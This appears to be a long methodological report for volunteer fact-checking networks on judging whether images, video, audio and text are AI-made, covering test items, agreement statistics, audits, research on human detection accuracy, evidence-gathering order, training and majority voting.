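Labels for known-answer items should come from original files or generation records. If the network uses only items on which earlier checkers agreed, it will select easy ones and may build the checkers' shared mistakes into the answers. Both authentic and AI-made items should include difficult cases, such as the real flood photograph that a phone's software has smoothed. Every file also needs the same compression and resizing as ordinary posts, or checkers may learn to recognise test items by their unusually clean images.

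Published fact-checks make poor test items because checkers can look up the answers. Roitero and colleagues dealt with this by giving workers a search engine that left out the sites with the expert verdicts. A network whose checkers search the open web can't do that, so it should commission unpublished photographs and generate its own fakes. Test items should have plausible captions and arrive through the normal queue in random order. The network should tell checkers that tests exist without saying which items they are, and it must keep its fakes from ever reaching the public.

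Test items also become less useful over time. The network should retire an item once it has explained the answer to a checker or people have discussed the item in a group chat. New image generators leave different traces, so last year's test set may show only that checkers can spot last year's fakes. Replacing part of the set every month or two would keep it current. The network should keep a small group of older items secret for comparison, because otherwise a fall in scores could mean either worse checking or harder tests.

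The number of items depends on how precise the result must be. For a share p of correct answers on n items, the 95% margin of error is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n).

If the network gets 90 of 100 items right, the margin of error is about 6 points, so its true accuracy on such items is plausibly between 84% and 96%. Halving that margin takes 400 items. Having 50 people answer the same 100 items doesn't narrow it in the same way, because those items may happen to be unusually easy.

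Individual scores are much less certain. A volunteer who judges 20 items a week, one of them a test, needs almost two years to answer 100 test items. Short tests can identify people who are guessing, but they shouldn't be used to rank competent checkers. Citizen-science projects have methods for estimating each person's error rates from sparse answers.

### False alarms, missed fakes and audits

The network should report false alarms as a share of authentic items and missed fakes as a share of AI-made items, because an overall score of 90% doesn't show which mistakes checkers make. It needs enough test items of each kind to measure both rates. If only 6 of 100 test items are AI-made and checkers catch 5, the 95% interval for the share they catch runs from about 44% to 97%. A test set of 100 authentic and 100 AI-made items is much more useful, even though it doesn't resemble the ordinary queue.

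These rates also help to correct a network's totals. Kim and colleagues had a language model judge whether pairs of criticisms made the same point, because there were 65,704 pairs. They labelled 164 pairs by hand and found that the model recognised 87.1% of matching pairs and correctly rejected 96.8% of the others. They then used a standard correction to estimate the true share of matches:

true share = (reported share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

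Sensitivity is the share of real matches that the model found, and specificity is the share of non-matches that it rejected. Suppose a network of checkers had the same error rates and called 6% of its items AI-made. The formula estimates the true share as (0.06 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.871 + 0.968 − 1), or about 3.3%. More than half of the network's "AI-made" verdicts would be false alarms, even though it would clear almost 97% of authentic items.

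This correction assumes that checkers make as many mistakes on real items as on test items. An audit checks the real verdicts directly. A specialist reinvestigates a random sample of the real items without seeing the network's original verdicts. The sample has to include items that the network called authentic, because the missed fakes are among them.

Suppose a network has called 600 items AI-made and 9,400 authentic, and a specialist audits 200 of each. The specialist finds 20 errors among the "AI-made" verdicts and 4 among the "authentic" ones. Scaled up to all 10,000 items, that is about 60 false alarms and 188 missed fakes. The network is correct on about 97.5% of items, yet it has missed roughly a quarter of the AI-made ones. The estimate of missed fakes rests on only 4 errors, so the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 470. Some items will have no recoverable original,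 and the network should report these separately instead of counting them as correct.

### Repeat judging and breakdowns

A network can also test whether checkers are consistent by giving them an old item again after several weeks, without showing their earlier verdict. Both judgements should use the same version of the rule and the same evidence, since someone who finds a new source has good reason to change their answer. If people often reverse their own answers on a question, disagreement between checkers is probably due in part to guesswork or unclear wording. A checker who always makes the same mistake will pass this test, so it can't replace known-answer items.

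New checkers should also judge some old items. If this year's volunteers call many more of last year's items AI-made than last year's volunteers did, the standard has changed, and a rising share of "AI-made" verdicts would be poor evidence that AI-made content is spreading.

Separate results for each language and media type matter because high accuracy on a large group can hide low accuracy on a small one. If checkers get 97% of 900 English-language images right and 77% of 100 Slovak audio clips, their overall accuracy is still 95%.

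Pooling different kinds of items can distort kappa even more. Suppose two checkers each call 90% of videos and 10% of photographs AI-made, but choose which ones at random. Kappa is zero for each type. If equal numbers of each are pooled, the checkers agree on 82% of items and would agree on 50% by chance. Kappa is then 0.64, only because both checkers call most videos and few photographs AI-made.

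The same caution applies to the separate questions about authenticity, context, truth and missing facts. Menzner and Leidner give the example of people who can't agree whether a drawing shows a rabbit or a duck but all agree that it shows no other animal. Adding more animals to the list raises average agreement, even though people still disagree about whether the drawing shows a rabbit or a duck.

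Full breakdowns require many test items. With five languages and three media types, testing each combination on 100 authentic and 100 AI-made items takes 3,000 items. Most networks will have to start with the combinations they see most often or those where a mistake would do the most damage, and publish the uncertainty for the rest.

### What counts as good agreement

The most cited cut-offs come from Landis and Koch, who call kappa values up to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the bands were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guideline.

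The verbal labels for kappa work badly for comparing networks, because equally skilled checkers can get different labels depending on what share of their items is AI-made. Suppose two checkers each judge 95% of authentic items and 95% of AI-made items correctly, and make their mistakes independently. If half of the items are AI-made, their kappa is 0.81, or "almost perfect". If 5% are AI-made, it is 0.45, or "moderate", and if 1% are, it is 0.14, or "slight".

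Applying the bands to AC1 is worse, since random labels reached 0.87 in the earlier example. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against doing so, but Kim and colleagues describe their AC1 values of 0.81 and 0.84 as "almost perfect".

James mentions a proposal to replace universal cut-offs with replication. A network could have a second group of checkers judge the same items and compare the two groups' verdicts. This tests the verdicts the network publishes, which matters more than whether any two individuals agree. The acceptable error rate should depend on what happens after a mistake. A network can accept more false alarms when it adds a note asking readers to wait for more evidence than when it labels someone's photograph of a crime as fake.

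| Measure | Decision it can support |
|---|---|
| Agreement on "AI-made" answers alone | Whether one checker's "AI-made" is enough or a second should confirm it |
| Kappa or alpha | Whether a new rule works better than the old one, on a similar mix of items |
| AC1 | None by itself; it can be a second figure beside kappa |
| Reliability of averaged ratings | Whether to publish a group's average when individuals disagree |
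| Known-answer items | Which languages and media types checkers can handle, and where they need training |
| Repeat judging | Whether to revise the wording, and whether results from different years are comparable |
| Audit of published verdicts | Which verdicts to correct, and what error rates to tell the public |

A small network that can do only one of these should probably start with the audit. Even 50 verdicts of each kind would reveal a serious problem, and the specialist's notes would provide difficult cases for the written rule.

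## Gathering evidence: what people can see and what they should look up

To judge whether AI made an item, most people start by looking or listening closely. This is usually more accurate than guessing, but not accurate enough to support a published verdict.

### How well people do by looking and listening

Older research gives a low baseline for accuracy. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues of 56 studies with 86,155 participants, which found overall accuracy of 55.5%. Cooke and colleagues' 2025 comparison of several media also found accuracy near chance.

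Newer video studies found slightly higher accuracy. In *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026), 973 US adults watched silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them made with Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. They correctly classified 61.5% of the AI-made clips and 63.5% of the authentic ones. In a smaller experiment, *Synthetic Realities* (Sarfraz, Karim and Kim, 2025), 87 viewers averaged 60%. They recognised 79% of the clips that a model had animated from a still image, but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description.

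*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov et al., 2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion using five-second silent clips of people speaking. Its volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, caught 52.6% of the AI-made clips, which the paper describes as barely above chance. But they called only 24% of the authentic clips fake. Someone guessing would call both kinds fake equally often, so the volunteers could tell them apart to some extent. Their average accuracy across the two kinds was 64%, close to the other video studies.

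Detection rates varied widely around that average, depending on the generator. The students caught 76.5% of the clips from Grok Imagine 1.0, but only 25.2% of those that a version of LTX 2.3 had generated from a real first frame. They also called 24% of authentic clips fake, so they evidently could not tell the LTX clips from real footage.

Results for still images vary even more. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people scored 54%. In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), 1,664 people judging faces from ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3 scored 85.2%. The choice of images explains much of the gap. Pavão deliberately picked difficult images. Two-thirds of Kim and Kim's images were AI-made, so always answering "AI" would have scored around 67%.

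Fakes from newer generators aren't always harder to spot. Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, tested 524 people on faces from five generators. Before any training, participants judged about 57% of single images correctly when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, released in 2020, and about 89% when they came from Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024. People notice that the newer model tends to make faces look polished and idealised. A network shouldn't count on this, because a deceiver can generate fifty faces and post the most ordinary one.

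For speech, Müller and Choong ran an online game in which 1,768 players judged whether English clips were real or fake. (Müller also works for the synthetic-voice company Resemble AI.) The fakes came from 138 voice systems, and players recognised 71.2% of them, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game (72.9%). But they recognised only 64.1% of the real recordings, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of real speech, but the recordings themselves may account for part of the fall, because some of the real clips came from collections that didn't exist in 2021.

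People seem to be worse at recognising a particular person's voice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker in 80% of cases.

People who often use chatbots for writing are much better at recognising AI-written text than people who rarely or never do. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid nine people to judge English non-fiction articles. The four who rarely or never used chatbots for writing caught 57% of the AI-written articles but also labelled about 52% of the human-written ones as AI, which is close to guessing. The five who often used them caught 93% of the AI-written articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human-written ones. Over 300 articles, some reworded to avoid detection, the majority verdict of these five was wrong once.

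Five people are a small sample, but after the first did well, Russell and colleagues recruited the other four for their experience with chatbots, and all four also did well. Familiarity with human writing alone seems to help less. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of such studies, includes one in which 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 members of the public couldn't distinguish AI-written news from human-written news.

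Russell and colleagues' study used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro, all from 2024, and it is an open question whether frequent users would do as well with today's models. *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) reports the encouraging result that an informed reader identified 54 of 60 paper introductions written by Claude. The reader caught all 30 of those in which the model had followed instructions to use the standard structure of a research introduction.

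A checker's confidence is a weak guide to their accuracy. Xue and colleagues asked people beforehand how many clips they would get right. The lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the highest-scoring quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Each person saw only 18 clips, so luck exaggerates the difference between the groups. Still, the groups' expectations differed by only five points while their scores differed by 37, so a network would learn little by asking volunteers how good they are.

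### What happens when a community discusses the evidence

r/RealOrAI is one of the Reddit communities whose members judge whether images, videos and audio clips are AI-made. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, studied its activity from May 2025 to April 2026. Each post is either a "help" post, from someone who doesn't know the answer, or a "guess" post, from someone who does and wants to test the others. Anyone who says an item is AI-made has to give a reason.

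After 12 hours an automated account, the RealOrAI-Bot, publishes a score from 0 (the community thinks the item is real) to 1 (the community thinks it is AI-made). On guess posts, the bot also asks the poster privately for the answer and then publishes it. The rules forbid revealing the answer earlier, so people comment without having seen it.

Of 898 guess posts, 285 had both a score and an answer. Elmas counted a score above 0.5 as a verdict of "AI" and found that the community was right on 72.3% of those 285. Calling every item real would have been right on 58%. The community wrongly judged 55 of the 166 authentic items to be AI and missed 24 of the 119 AI-made ones.

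Elmas compares this with the online game "Real or Not", in which about 12,500 people working alone made some 287,000 judgements and were right 62% of the time. The game used different items, so the gap doesn't show that discussion helps. A fairer comparison is with individual members of the same community, whose reasoned comments were right 66% of the time.

Elmas also took the majority verdict of the comments that gave explicit reasons, and sorted the posts by how many such comments they had:

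| Reasoned comments | Posts | Majority verdict right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 65% |
| 2, both agreeing | 26 | 65% |
| 3 | 20 | 45% |
| 4 or more | 27 | 85% |

Elmas concludes that combining comments helps once there are enough of them, but the samples are too small to determine how many are enough. The 95% interval runs from about 26% to 66% for three comments and from about 68% to 94% for four or more. Posts that attract many reasoned comments may also be easier to judge, perhaps because they contain something definite to point out.

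The community became more suspicious during the year. The odds that it would call an authentic item AI-made rose by about 16% a month. It also seemed to get better at catching AI-made items, which roughly offset its growing suspicion of authentic ones. Accuracy declined according to the paper's introduction, but the paper's results show no significant change.

Part of the problem may be the evidence people use. Elmas had language models sort 10,745 reasoned comments by the kind of reason they gave. In 70.5% of them, the commenter pointed to something seen or heard, such as a strange hand or a blurred background. Only 3.9% mentioned checking where the item came from (its provenance), for example with a reverse image search. Commenters who checked provenance concluded "AI" 32% of the time, compared with 53% for all comments. This makes sense, because finding the original often shows that a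 picture is authentic, and this community's main mistake is judging authentic pictures to be AI.

Provenance appeared much more often in the short discussion summaries that the bot began publishing in February 2026 (20.6%). Some increase is expected because a summary covers a whole thread. If each comment has a 3.9% chance of mentioning provenance, six comments have a 21% chance of including at least one mention. But visual and audio cues did not become more common in the summaries (68.8%), so the summaries do seem to emphasise provenance. One person who finds the source can apparently change the outcome of a whole thread, so one person with a wrong source could also mislead the others.

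The accuracy figures call for caution for several reasons. The labels treated as true came from the posters, only 37% of whom supplied one, and a poster can be mistaken or lying. People also choose images for guess posts to fool others, so the authentic ones probably look stranger than ordinary photographs. Commenters can read each other's answers and may follow the first confident one. The ban on revealing answers may also discourage members from looking for the source, so 3.9% probably understates how often they would do so in other settings.

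### Why an "AI" verdict means less when fakes are rare

The community's error rates have different consequences on a platform where most items are authentic. If p is the share of items that are AI-made, s the share of those that checkers catch, and f the share of authentic items that they wrongly flag, then

share of "AI" verdicts that are right = sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

On r/RealOrAI, s was 95/119, or 0.80, and f was 55/166, or 0.33. The table applies these rates to 1,000 items.

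| Share of items AI-made | AI-made items flagged | Authentic items flagged | "AI" verdicts that are right | "Real" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42% (as in the study) | 333 | 193 | 63% | 82% |
| 10% | 80 | 298 | 21% | 97% |
| 1% | 8 | 328 | 2% | 99.7% |

When a tenth of items are AI-made, about four in five "AI" verdicts are wrong, because checkers see many more authentic items that they could mistake for AI. "Real" verdicts are right more often for the same reason.

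Ordinary authentic posts would probably cause fewer false alarms than ones chosen to fool people. But if checkers flagged only 10% of authentic items as AI, an "AI" verdict would still be right only 47% of the time. For 90% of "AI" verdicts to be right, checkers could flag only about 1% of authentic items. No experiment with ordinary viewers or listeners found a false-alarm rate close to that, so a network needs evidence from outside the item.

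### An order of work for the checker

After a minor earthquake in England in December 2025, someone posted an AI-generated picture showing severe damage to Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*). Suppose a volunteer had received the picture before the inspection.

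The volunteer should first look for the earliest copy by running the picture, or a few still frames if it's a video, through more than one reverse image search and opening the oldest results. A copy from before the earthquake would prove the caption wrong, whether or not AI made the picture. A copy from 2015 would also practically rule out a modern generator, if the website set the date and the user couldn't change it.

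An early copy may also lead to an artist who labelled the picture as AI-made, or to the photograph that a generator started from. The Global Investigative Journalism Network's *AI Detection Reporting Guide* describes a video of a supposed Israeli strike on Iran's Evin Prison that someone had generated from a photograph taken in 2023. If the search finds nothing, the volunteer has learned little, because search engines miss private groups and much of what people posted in the last hour.

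Searching for the claim is riskier than searching for the picture. Kamali and colleagues cite Aslett and others (2024), who found that searching online to check false stories could make people more likely to believe them. One explanation is that searching for a rumour's wording mostly returns other copies of it.

Next, the volunteer should look for footage that somebody else recorded. Ten accounts sharing the same picture count as one source, even if some have cropped or mirrored it. For the bridge, the volunteer could look for a passer-by's photograph or footage from a nearby webcam. If it showed the bridge intact after the earthquake, the claim would be false. Footage of damage would confirm the claim, but the first picture could still be AI-made, like the images that exaggerated the incident between Hungary and Ukraine. Finding no other footage is informative only when many people with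 phones must have been there, such as at a daytime explosion in a city centre.

Checking for content credentials and watermarks comes third because the earliest copy is most likely to have them. Content credentials are a signed record attached to a file under a standard called C2PA, and they can show which camera or program produced the file and how it was later edited. A watermark is a signal that a generator hides in the image, video or sound itself. Google's version is called SynthID, and its video generator, Veo 3, adds it automatically.

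A valid credential from an AI tool is strong evidence that the tool made or edited the file. The volunteer still has to find out which, because someone may have only used it to remove a lamp post from a real photograph. A credential from a camera shows that the camera produced the file, but someone could have staged the scene or photographed a screen. SynthID can't identify pictures from generators that don't use it.

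A missing credential or watermark does not show whether a file is authentic or AI-generated. As Elmas notes, social media platforms often strip this data from files, and many generators never add it. Software can also identify AI images by certain traces, but in tests Elmas cites, attackers who knew how the method worked removed or forged those traces in more than 80% of cases. Ordinary metadata, such as the date and camera model, is even less reliable because free software can change it.

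If the question is still open, the volunteer should contact whoever first posted the picture, because most people who shared it won't know where it came from. The volunteer should ask where the poster stood, what they saw, and whether they can send the original file and the shots taken before and after it. A series of unedited files that match the place and the light is good evidence of a real recording. A refusal isn't evidence of a fake, because people at the scene of an emergency have more urgent things to do, and some would be in danger if they were identified.

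The volunteer should also ask someone who can check the claim directly, in this case Network Rail. For a suspicious voice message, GIJN advises calling the supposed speaker back on an official number. The volunteer shouldn't use a number given in the message, since the person who faked the voice may answer it.

Visual cues come last, and they work best when the volunteer can compare them with something. If the bridge in the picture has the wrong number of arches, anyone can confirm that with an older photograph. GIJN points out leafless shrubs in the Evin Prison video, which supposedly showed summer. But a second checker can't verify an impression that the stone looks too smooth. Volunteers should use a large screen if possible. In Kim and Kim's experiment, computer users scored 3.7 points higher than phone users, although people chose their own devices.

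Appearance is left until the end mainly because first impressions influence the search. Someone who has already decided that a picture is fake may stop at the first odd detail and never look for the original. If none of the five steps settles the matter, the verdict should be "cannot tell".

Text usually offers less to look up, because people can copy it without leaving a trace. A checker can still open the sources it cites, search for distinctive sentences and ask the author for drafts. An invented source is a serious fault whoever wrote the text. A chatbot's answer is known to be AI-written, so the checker can start by checking its claims and sources.

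### Training, and guides that go out of date

Training can help people judge content by how it looks, but the gains are modest, and earlier courses often made people too suspicious. Kamali and colleagues describe training by Chen and others (2025) that improved recognition of AI-made faces by nearly 20 percentage points but reduced recognition of real ones by 5. They also cite a 2023 experiment by Bray and others, in which a written checklist without pictures or feedback made no significant difference.

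Kamali and colleagues gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk with 50 AI-made and 7 real example images. The analysts judged one set of 40 images before the talk and another set of 40 after it, with two groups seeing the sets in opposite orders. The paper reports a gain of 9 points overall and 14 points on real images. However, these figures come from a regression term that, in this design, measures how much the two sets differed in difficulty.

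Comparing judgements of the same images gives a better estimate. Analysts scored 72% without the training and about 78% with it on one set, and about 68% and 73% on the other. The training therefore added 5 or 6 points overall, roughly 8 on AI-made images and 3 on real ones. This is still a good result for half an hour of training, especially as accuracy on real images didn't fall. But every analyst took the training, so practice may explain part of the gain. The experiment also took place in 2024, with images from that period.

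Guo and colleagues compared general training, which covered flaws from five generators, with training on the flaws of just one. Single-generator training raised accuracy on single images from 82% to 94% for GPT-5 faces and from 89% to 97% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces. General training left accuracy at about 75% for GPT-5 faces and reduced it from 88% to 81% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 faces, perhaps because participants were looking for flaws that the newer models don't have. Guo and colleagues found malformed teeth and mismatched spectacles in images from some older generators, but in none of their samples from Stable Diffusion 3.5 or GPT-5.

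Generator-specific training is hard to apply because a checker rarely knows which generator to suspect. Five months later, the 342 participants who came back showed no significant decline in accuracy. But the faces came from the same generators, so this shows that they remembered the lessons, not whether the lessons would work on newer models.

Written guides have the same weakness. GIJN warns that extra fingers and garbled lettering, which exposed many fakes in 2023, are no longer reliable signs. Its guide describes an experienced fact-checker who declared an AI-generated image authentic because the hand had five fingers. When few AI-made pictures have a given flaw, its absence is only weak evidence that a picture is authentic. Suppose that garbled lettering appears in 10% of AI-made pictures and, because of compression, in 5% of authentic ones. If a tenth of all pictures are AI-made, garbled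 lettering raises the chance that a picture is AI-made from 10% to 18%, while clean lettering lowers it only to about 9.5%.

The best-known guide for text is *Signs of AI writing*, which Wikipedia's volunteer editors maintain to help one another find undisclosed chatbot prose. It lists habits such as inflated claims about a subject's importance, stock words and vague references to unnamed experts, with examples from Wikipedia. The editors warn that people also write in these ways, since chatbots learned from human text. The guide also lists things people leave behind when they copy from a chatbot, such as a web link with a tag naming ChatGPT. These are better evidence than style because human writers have little reason to produce them, though a tagged link may only mean that the writer used a chatbot to find the source.

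Russell and colleagues' experiment shows how quickly such habits can stop being useful. One of their five frequent users, who relied heavily on typical AI vocabulary, caught 97% of the GPT-4o articles and accused no human writers. With Claude, the same person caught 80% of the articles and wrongly accused 30% of the human writers. Another, who took informal writing as a sign of a human author, caught 87% of the GPT-4o articles but only 17% of those by o1-pro, and none when o1-pro had instructions to sound more human. The group's majority vote still worked because the other members relied on different clues.

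Feedback is one way to notice such a change early. In Müller and Choong's game, players saw the right answer after every clip. They scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who played more than 15 rounds reached 71%, though better players may have played longer. Accuracy stopped improving after about 20 rounds. A network could hold a session of about 20 rounds whenever an important new generator appears, using equal numbers of authentic and AI-made items.

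Each entry in a network's own guide should have a date, the generators it applies to, and an authentic item that shows the same sign. An editor can use recent known-answer items to count how often the sign appears in AI-made and authentic material. Once it is about equally common in both, the editor should remove it, even if checkers still find it convincing.

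## How many people should judge each item, and when majority voting fails

Once several checkers have judged an item, the network needs an aggregation rule to combine their judgements into one verdict. The simplest is majority voting. Under some conditions a majority is much more accurate than its individual members, but under others adding checkers makes the verdict less accurate.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

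The French mathematician Condorcet set out the case for majorities in 1785. His theorem assumes that there are two possible answers, that every checker has the same probability p of choosing the correct one, and that their votes are independent. Independence means that one checker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. For an odd number of checkers n, the probability that the majority is right is

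P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n.

Here k is the number of checkers who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k people from n. If five checkers are each right 70% of the time, the chances that exactly three, four or five are right are 30.9%, 36.0% and 16.8%, which add up to an 84% chance that the majority is right.

| Each checker is right | Majority of 5 | Majority of 9 | Majority of 25 |
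|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| 55% | 59% | 62% | 69% |
| 60% | 68% | 73% | 85% |
| 70% | 84% | 90% | 98% |

Adding checkers makes a majority vote more accurate when each checker is right more than 50% of the time, and less accurate below that. Two new checkers can change the result only if the existing majority led by one vote and both vote against it. If each checker is right with probability p, the two correct a wrong majority p/(1 − p) times as often as they overturn a right one. At 70%, they make seven corrections for every three new mistakes, and at 45%, they make nine for every eleven.

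Adding checkers helps little when each one is only slightly better than chance. In the experiments described earlier, people who judged videos by eye were right about 60% to 64% of the time. If each person is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of nine would be right only 73% of the time, even if their votes were independent.

### When checkers make the same mistakes

Votes are rarely independent, even when checkers never communicate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that secret voting stops people from influencing one another but doesn't remove common causes, such as shared evidence, training or working conditions. The five checkers who called a real flood photograph AI-made because of its smooth textures could all have made the same mistake voting in separate rooms.

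The usual way to express this loss is the effective number of judgements. If ρ is the correlation between any two checkers' errors, n checkers are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average, which is 1/n of a single vote's variance when votes are independent and (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n of it when they are correlated. Ten checkers with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about 2.7 independent ones, and a hundred are worth about 3.3. At 70% individual accuracy, the ten would therefore do about as well as three independent checkers, who reach 78%, when ten independent checkers would reach 90%.

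A network can estimate ρ from known-answer items. Suppose checkers miss 30% of AI-made items. Two independent checkers would both miss an item 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). If both actually miss it 15% of the time, ρ is (0.15 − 0.09) / (0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.29. Authentic items need a separate estimate, because checkers may share a habit that causes false alarms but not missed fakes.

When ρ is that high, adding a different kind of checker helps more than adding another of the same kind. Someone who speaks the language in the video or uses a different search engine is less likely to repeat the group's mistake.

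### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose checkers are right 90% of the time on three-quarters of items and 30% of the time on the rest, perhaps because a new generator made them. Their average accuracy is 75%, and applying Condorcet's formula to that average gives 95% accuracy for a majority vote of nine. But the majority would actually be right on almost all the easy items and only 10% of the hard ones, or 77% overall. A majority of five would do slightly better, at 78%, and the accuracy of a very large crowd would fall to 75%.

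The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a revised theorem that allows for this. The theorem assumes that votes are independent given the circumstances of a case, including its evidence, and that those circumstances help people more often than they mislead them. Larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at roughly the share of cases where the circumstances favor the right answer, because adding people doesn't correct for misleading evidence.

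A network should therefore decide how many people judge each type of item based on its results for that type. In the example, the hard items need better evidence or a specialist, because adding volunteers makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

### Ten judgements on each of 96 videos

A recent experiment with manipulated videos shows both problems. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (Soprano, Cioci and Mizzaro, 2026) used 48 videos from each of two research collections, AV-Deepfake1M and the Trusted Media Challenge (TMC). The median length was 7 seconds for AV-Deepfake1M and 56 seconds for TMC. Each set of 48 had 12 authentic videos, 12 with altered sound, 12 with altered pictures and 12 with both altered.

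The researchers recruited 240 online workers, nearly all in the United States, and had each judge four videos. A pilot had used eight, but workers seemed to miss more manipulations in longer sessions. Each video received ten independent judgements, at a cost of £3.75. Workers said whether the video was authentic or manipulated. If they chose manipulated, they also said whether the fault was in the sound, the picture or both, and when it appeared. The researchers took the majority answer as the verdict and counted a 5–5 tie as "authentic".

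| | AV-Deepfake1M | TMC |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.113 | 0.353 |
| Manipulated videos missed, single judgements | 55% | 37% |
| Manipulated videos missed, majority vote | 72% | 44% |
| Authentic videos flagged, single judgements | 22.5% | 22.5% |
| Authentic videos flagged, majority vote | 8% | 8% |

Voting reduced false alarms but increased missed fakes. The 8% false-alarm rate is one video out of twelve, so the true rate could be anywhere from almost zero to over a third. The evidence for the missed fakes is stronger, and they seem to have had different causes in the two collections.

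On AV-Deepfake1M, workers caught a manipulation only 45% of the time. If every manipulated video had been equally hard to detect and the workers had voted independently, 27% of those videos would have received flags from at least six of ten workers. The actual share was 28%, so the low individual rate is enough to explain why a majority flagged so few.

On TMC, workers caught 63%. By the same calculation, the majority should have caught 71%, but it caught only 56%. Based on the published agreement figures, workers' errors had a correlation of about 0.26 on TMC, compared with 0.07 on AV-Deepfake1M. Ten judgements therefore gave about as much information as three independent ones on TMC and six on AV-Deepfake1M. TMC videos with both sound and picture manipulated were much harder than the others. Workers missed 58% of these manipulations, but only 28% of those in the sound alone and 23% of those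 in the picture alone.

These shared errors also help explain why alpha was higher on TMC. If workers with the same accuracy had made independent errors, alpha would have been only about 0.13. Much of the workers' agreement came from getting the same videos right and the same videos wrong.

Soprano and colleagues also tried Dempster-Shafer aggregation instead of counting votes. This method weights each answer as evidence according to the worker's reliability on other videos and treats the remaining weight as uncertainty, so an unreliable worker has little influence. On AV-Deepfake1M, it caught 13 of the 36 manipulated videos, up from 10, but wrongly flagged 3 of the 12 authentic ones, up from 1. On TMC, it caught 24, up from 20, and wrongly flagged 2, up from 1. The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant.

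Weighting may not produce the same shift towards catching fakes in a verification network. Each worker in the study judged four videos, so the weight on each answer was based on only that worker's three other answers. Three-quarters of the videos were manipulated, which probably made workers who often answered "manipulated" look reliable. In an ordinary queue, where most items are authentic, the same method could favour people who rarely flag anything.

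Workers were much worse at naming the altered channel. Combining the answers of everyone who flagged a video gave the right channel for 34% of manipulated AV-Deepfake1M videos and 14% of TMC ones, compared with 33% for guessing among the three options. When both channels were altered, workers who flagged the video usually named only one, perhaps the one with the more obvious fault. On TMC, workers blamed the picture in 72% of their flags on videos with altered sound. A new voice can be out of sync with the speaker's lips, which may look like a fault in the picture. The instructions also didn't include turning the sound on before the first video, so some workers may have started without it.

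The reported times were more useful, because they were close enough together to tell a specialist where to start looking. The middle half of the reports for a typical video spanned 19% of its length on AV-Deepfake1M and 6% on TMC. At the median video lengths, that is about 1.4 seconds on AV-Deepfake1M and 3.5 seconds on TMC, so the reports were closer together in seconds on AV-Deepfake1M, although Soprano and colleagues conclude that workers agreed better on TMC.

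They also suggest prioritizing videos on which workers disagree. This would help with close votes, but it wouldn't find a fake that nine of ten workers called authentic.

### Whether crowds match fact-checkers

Experiments with news articles have reached opposite conclusions about whether a crowd can match a professional. In the study by Allen and colleagues, 1,128 Americans each rated 20 of 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening sentence. The ratings of three fact-checkers correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When laypeople could also see the publisher's name, the average of eight ratings correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58, which was not significantly lower than 0.62. With 22 ratings, the correlation was 0.66, which was significantly higher. Ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

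This comparison somewhat favours the crowd. Allen and colleagues compared laypeople with the average of three fact-checkers, but compared the fact-checkers with one another individually. An average is easier to predict because averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings. The crowd's correlation of 0.66 with the average corresponds to about 0.57 with a single fact-checker, slightly below the correlation of 0.62 between fact-checkers. The crowd was also less accurate on articles that divided the fact-checkers, as a crowd of 26 could correctly classify 74% of these, compared with about 83% of the articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous.

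*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale* (Martel, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the evidence and also favoured crowds. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the review found that the combined judgements of as few as 20 people correlate with those of professionals. Three of the review's four authors had worked on the earlier study, so its support isn't entirely independent.

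Crowds did worse on fresh news. *Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular articles within 72 hours of publication. A professional agreed with the most common answer among the other professionals 72.8% of the time. Crowds using simple voting rules agreed with the professionals less than 63% of the time, or less than 64% when they included only people with high political knowledge. The best machine-learning models using the crowd's answers reached 68%, on a set of articles where the professional figure was 69.4%.

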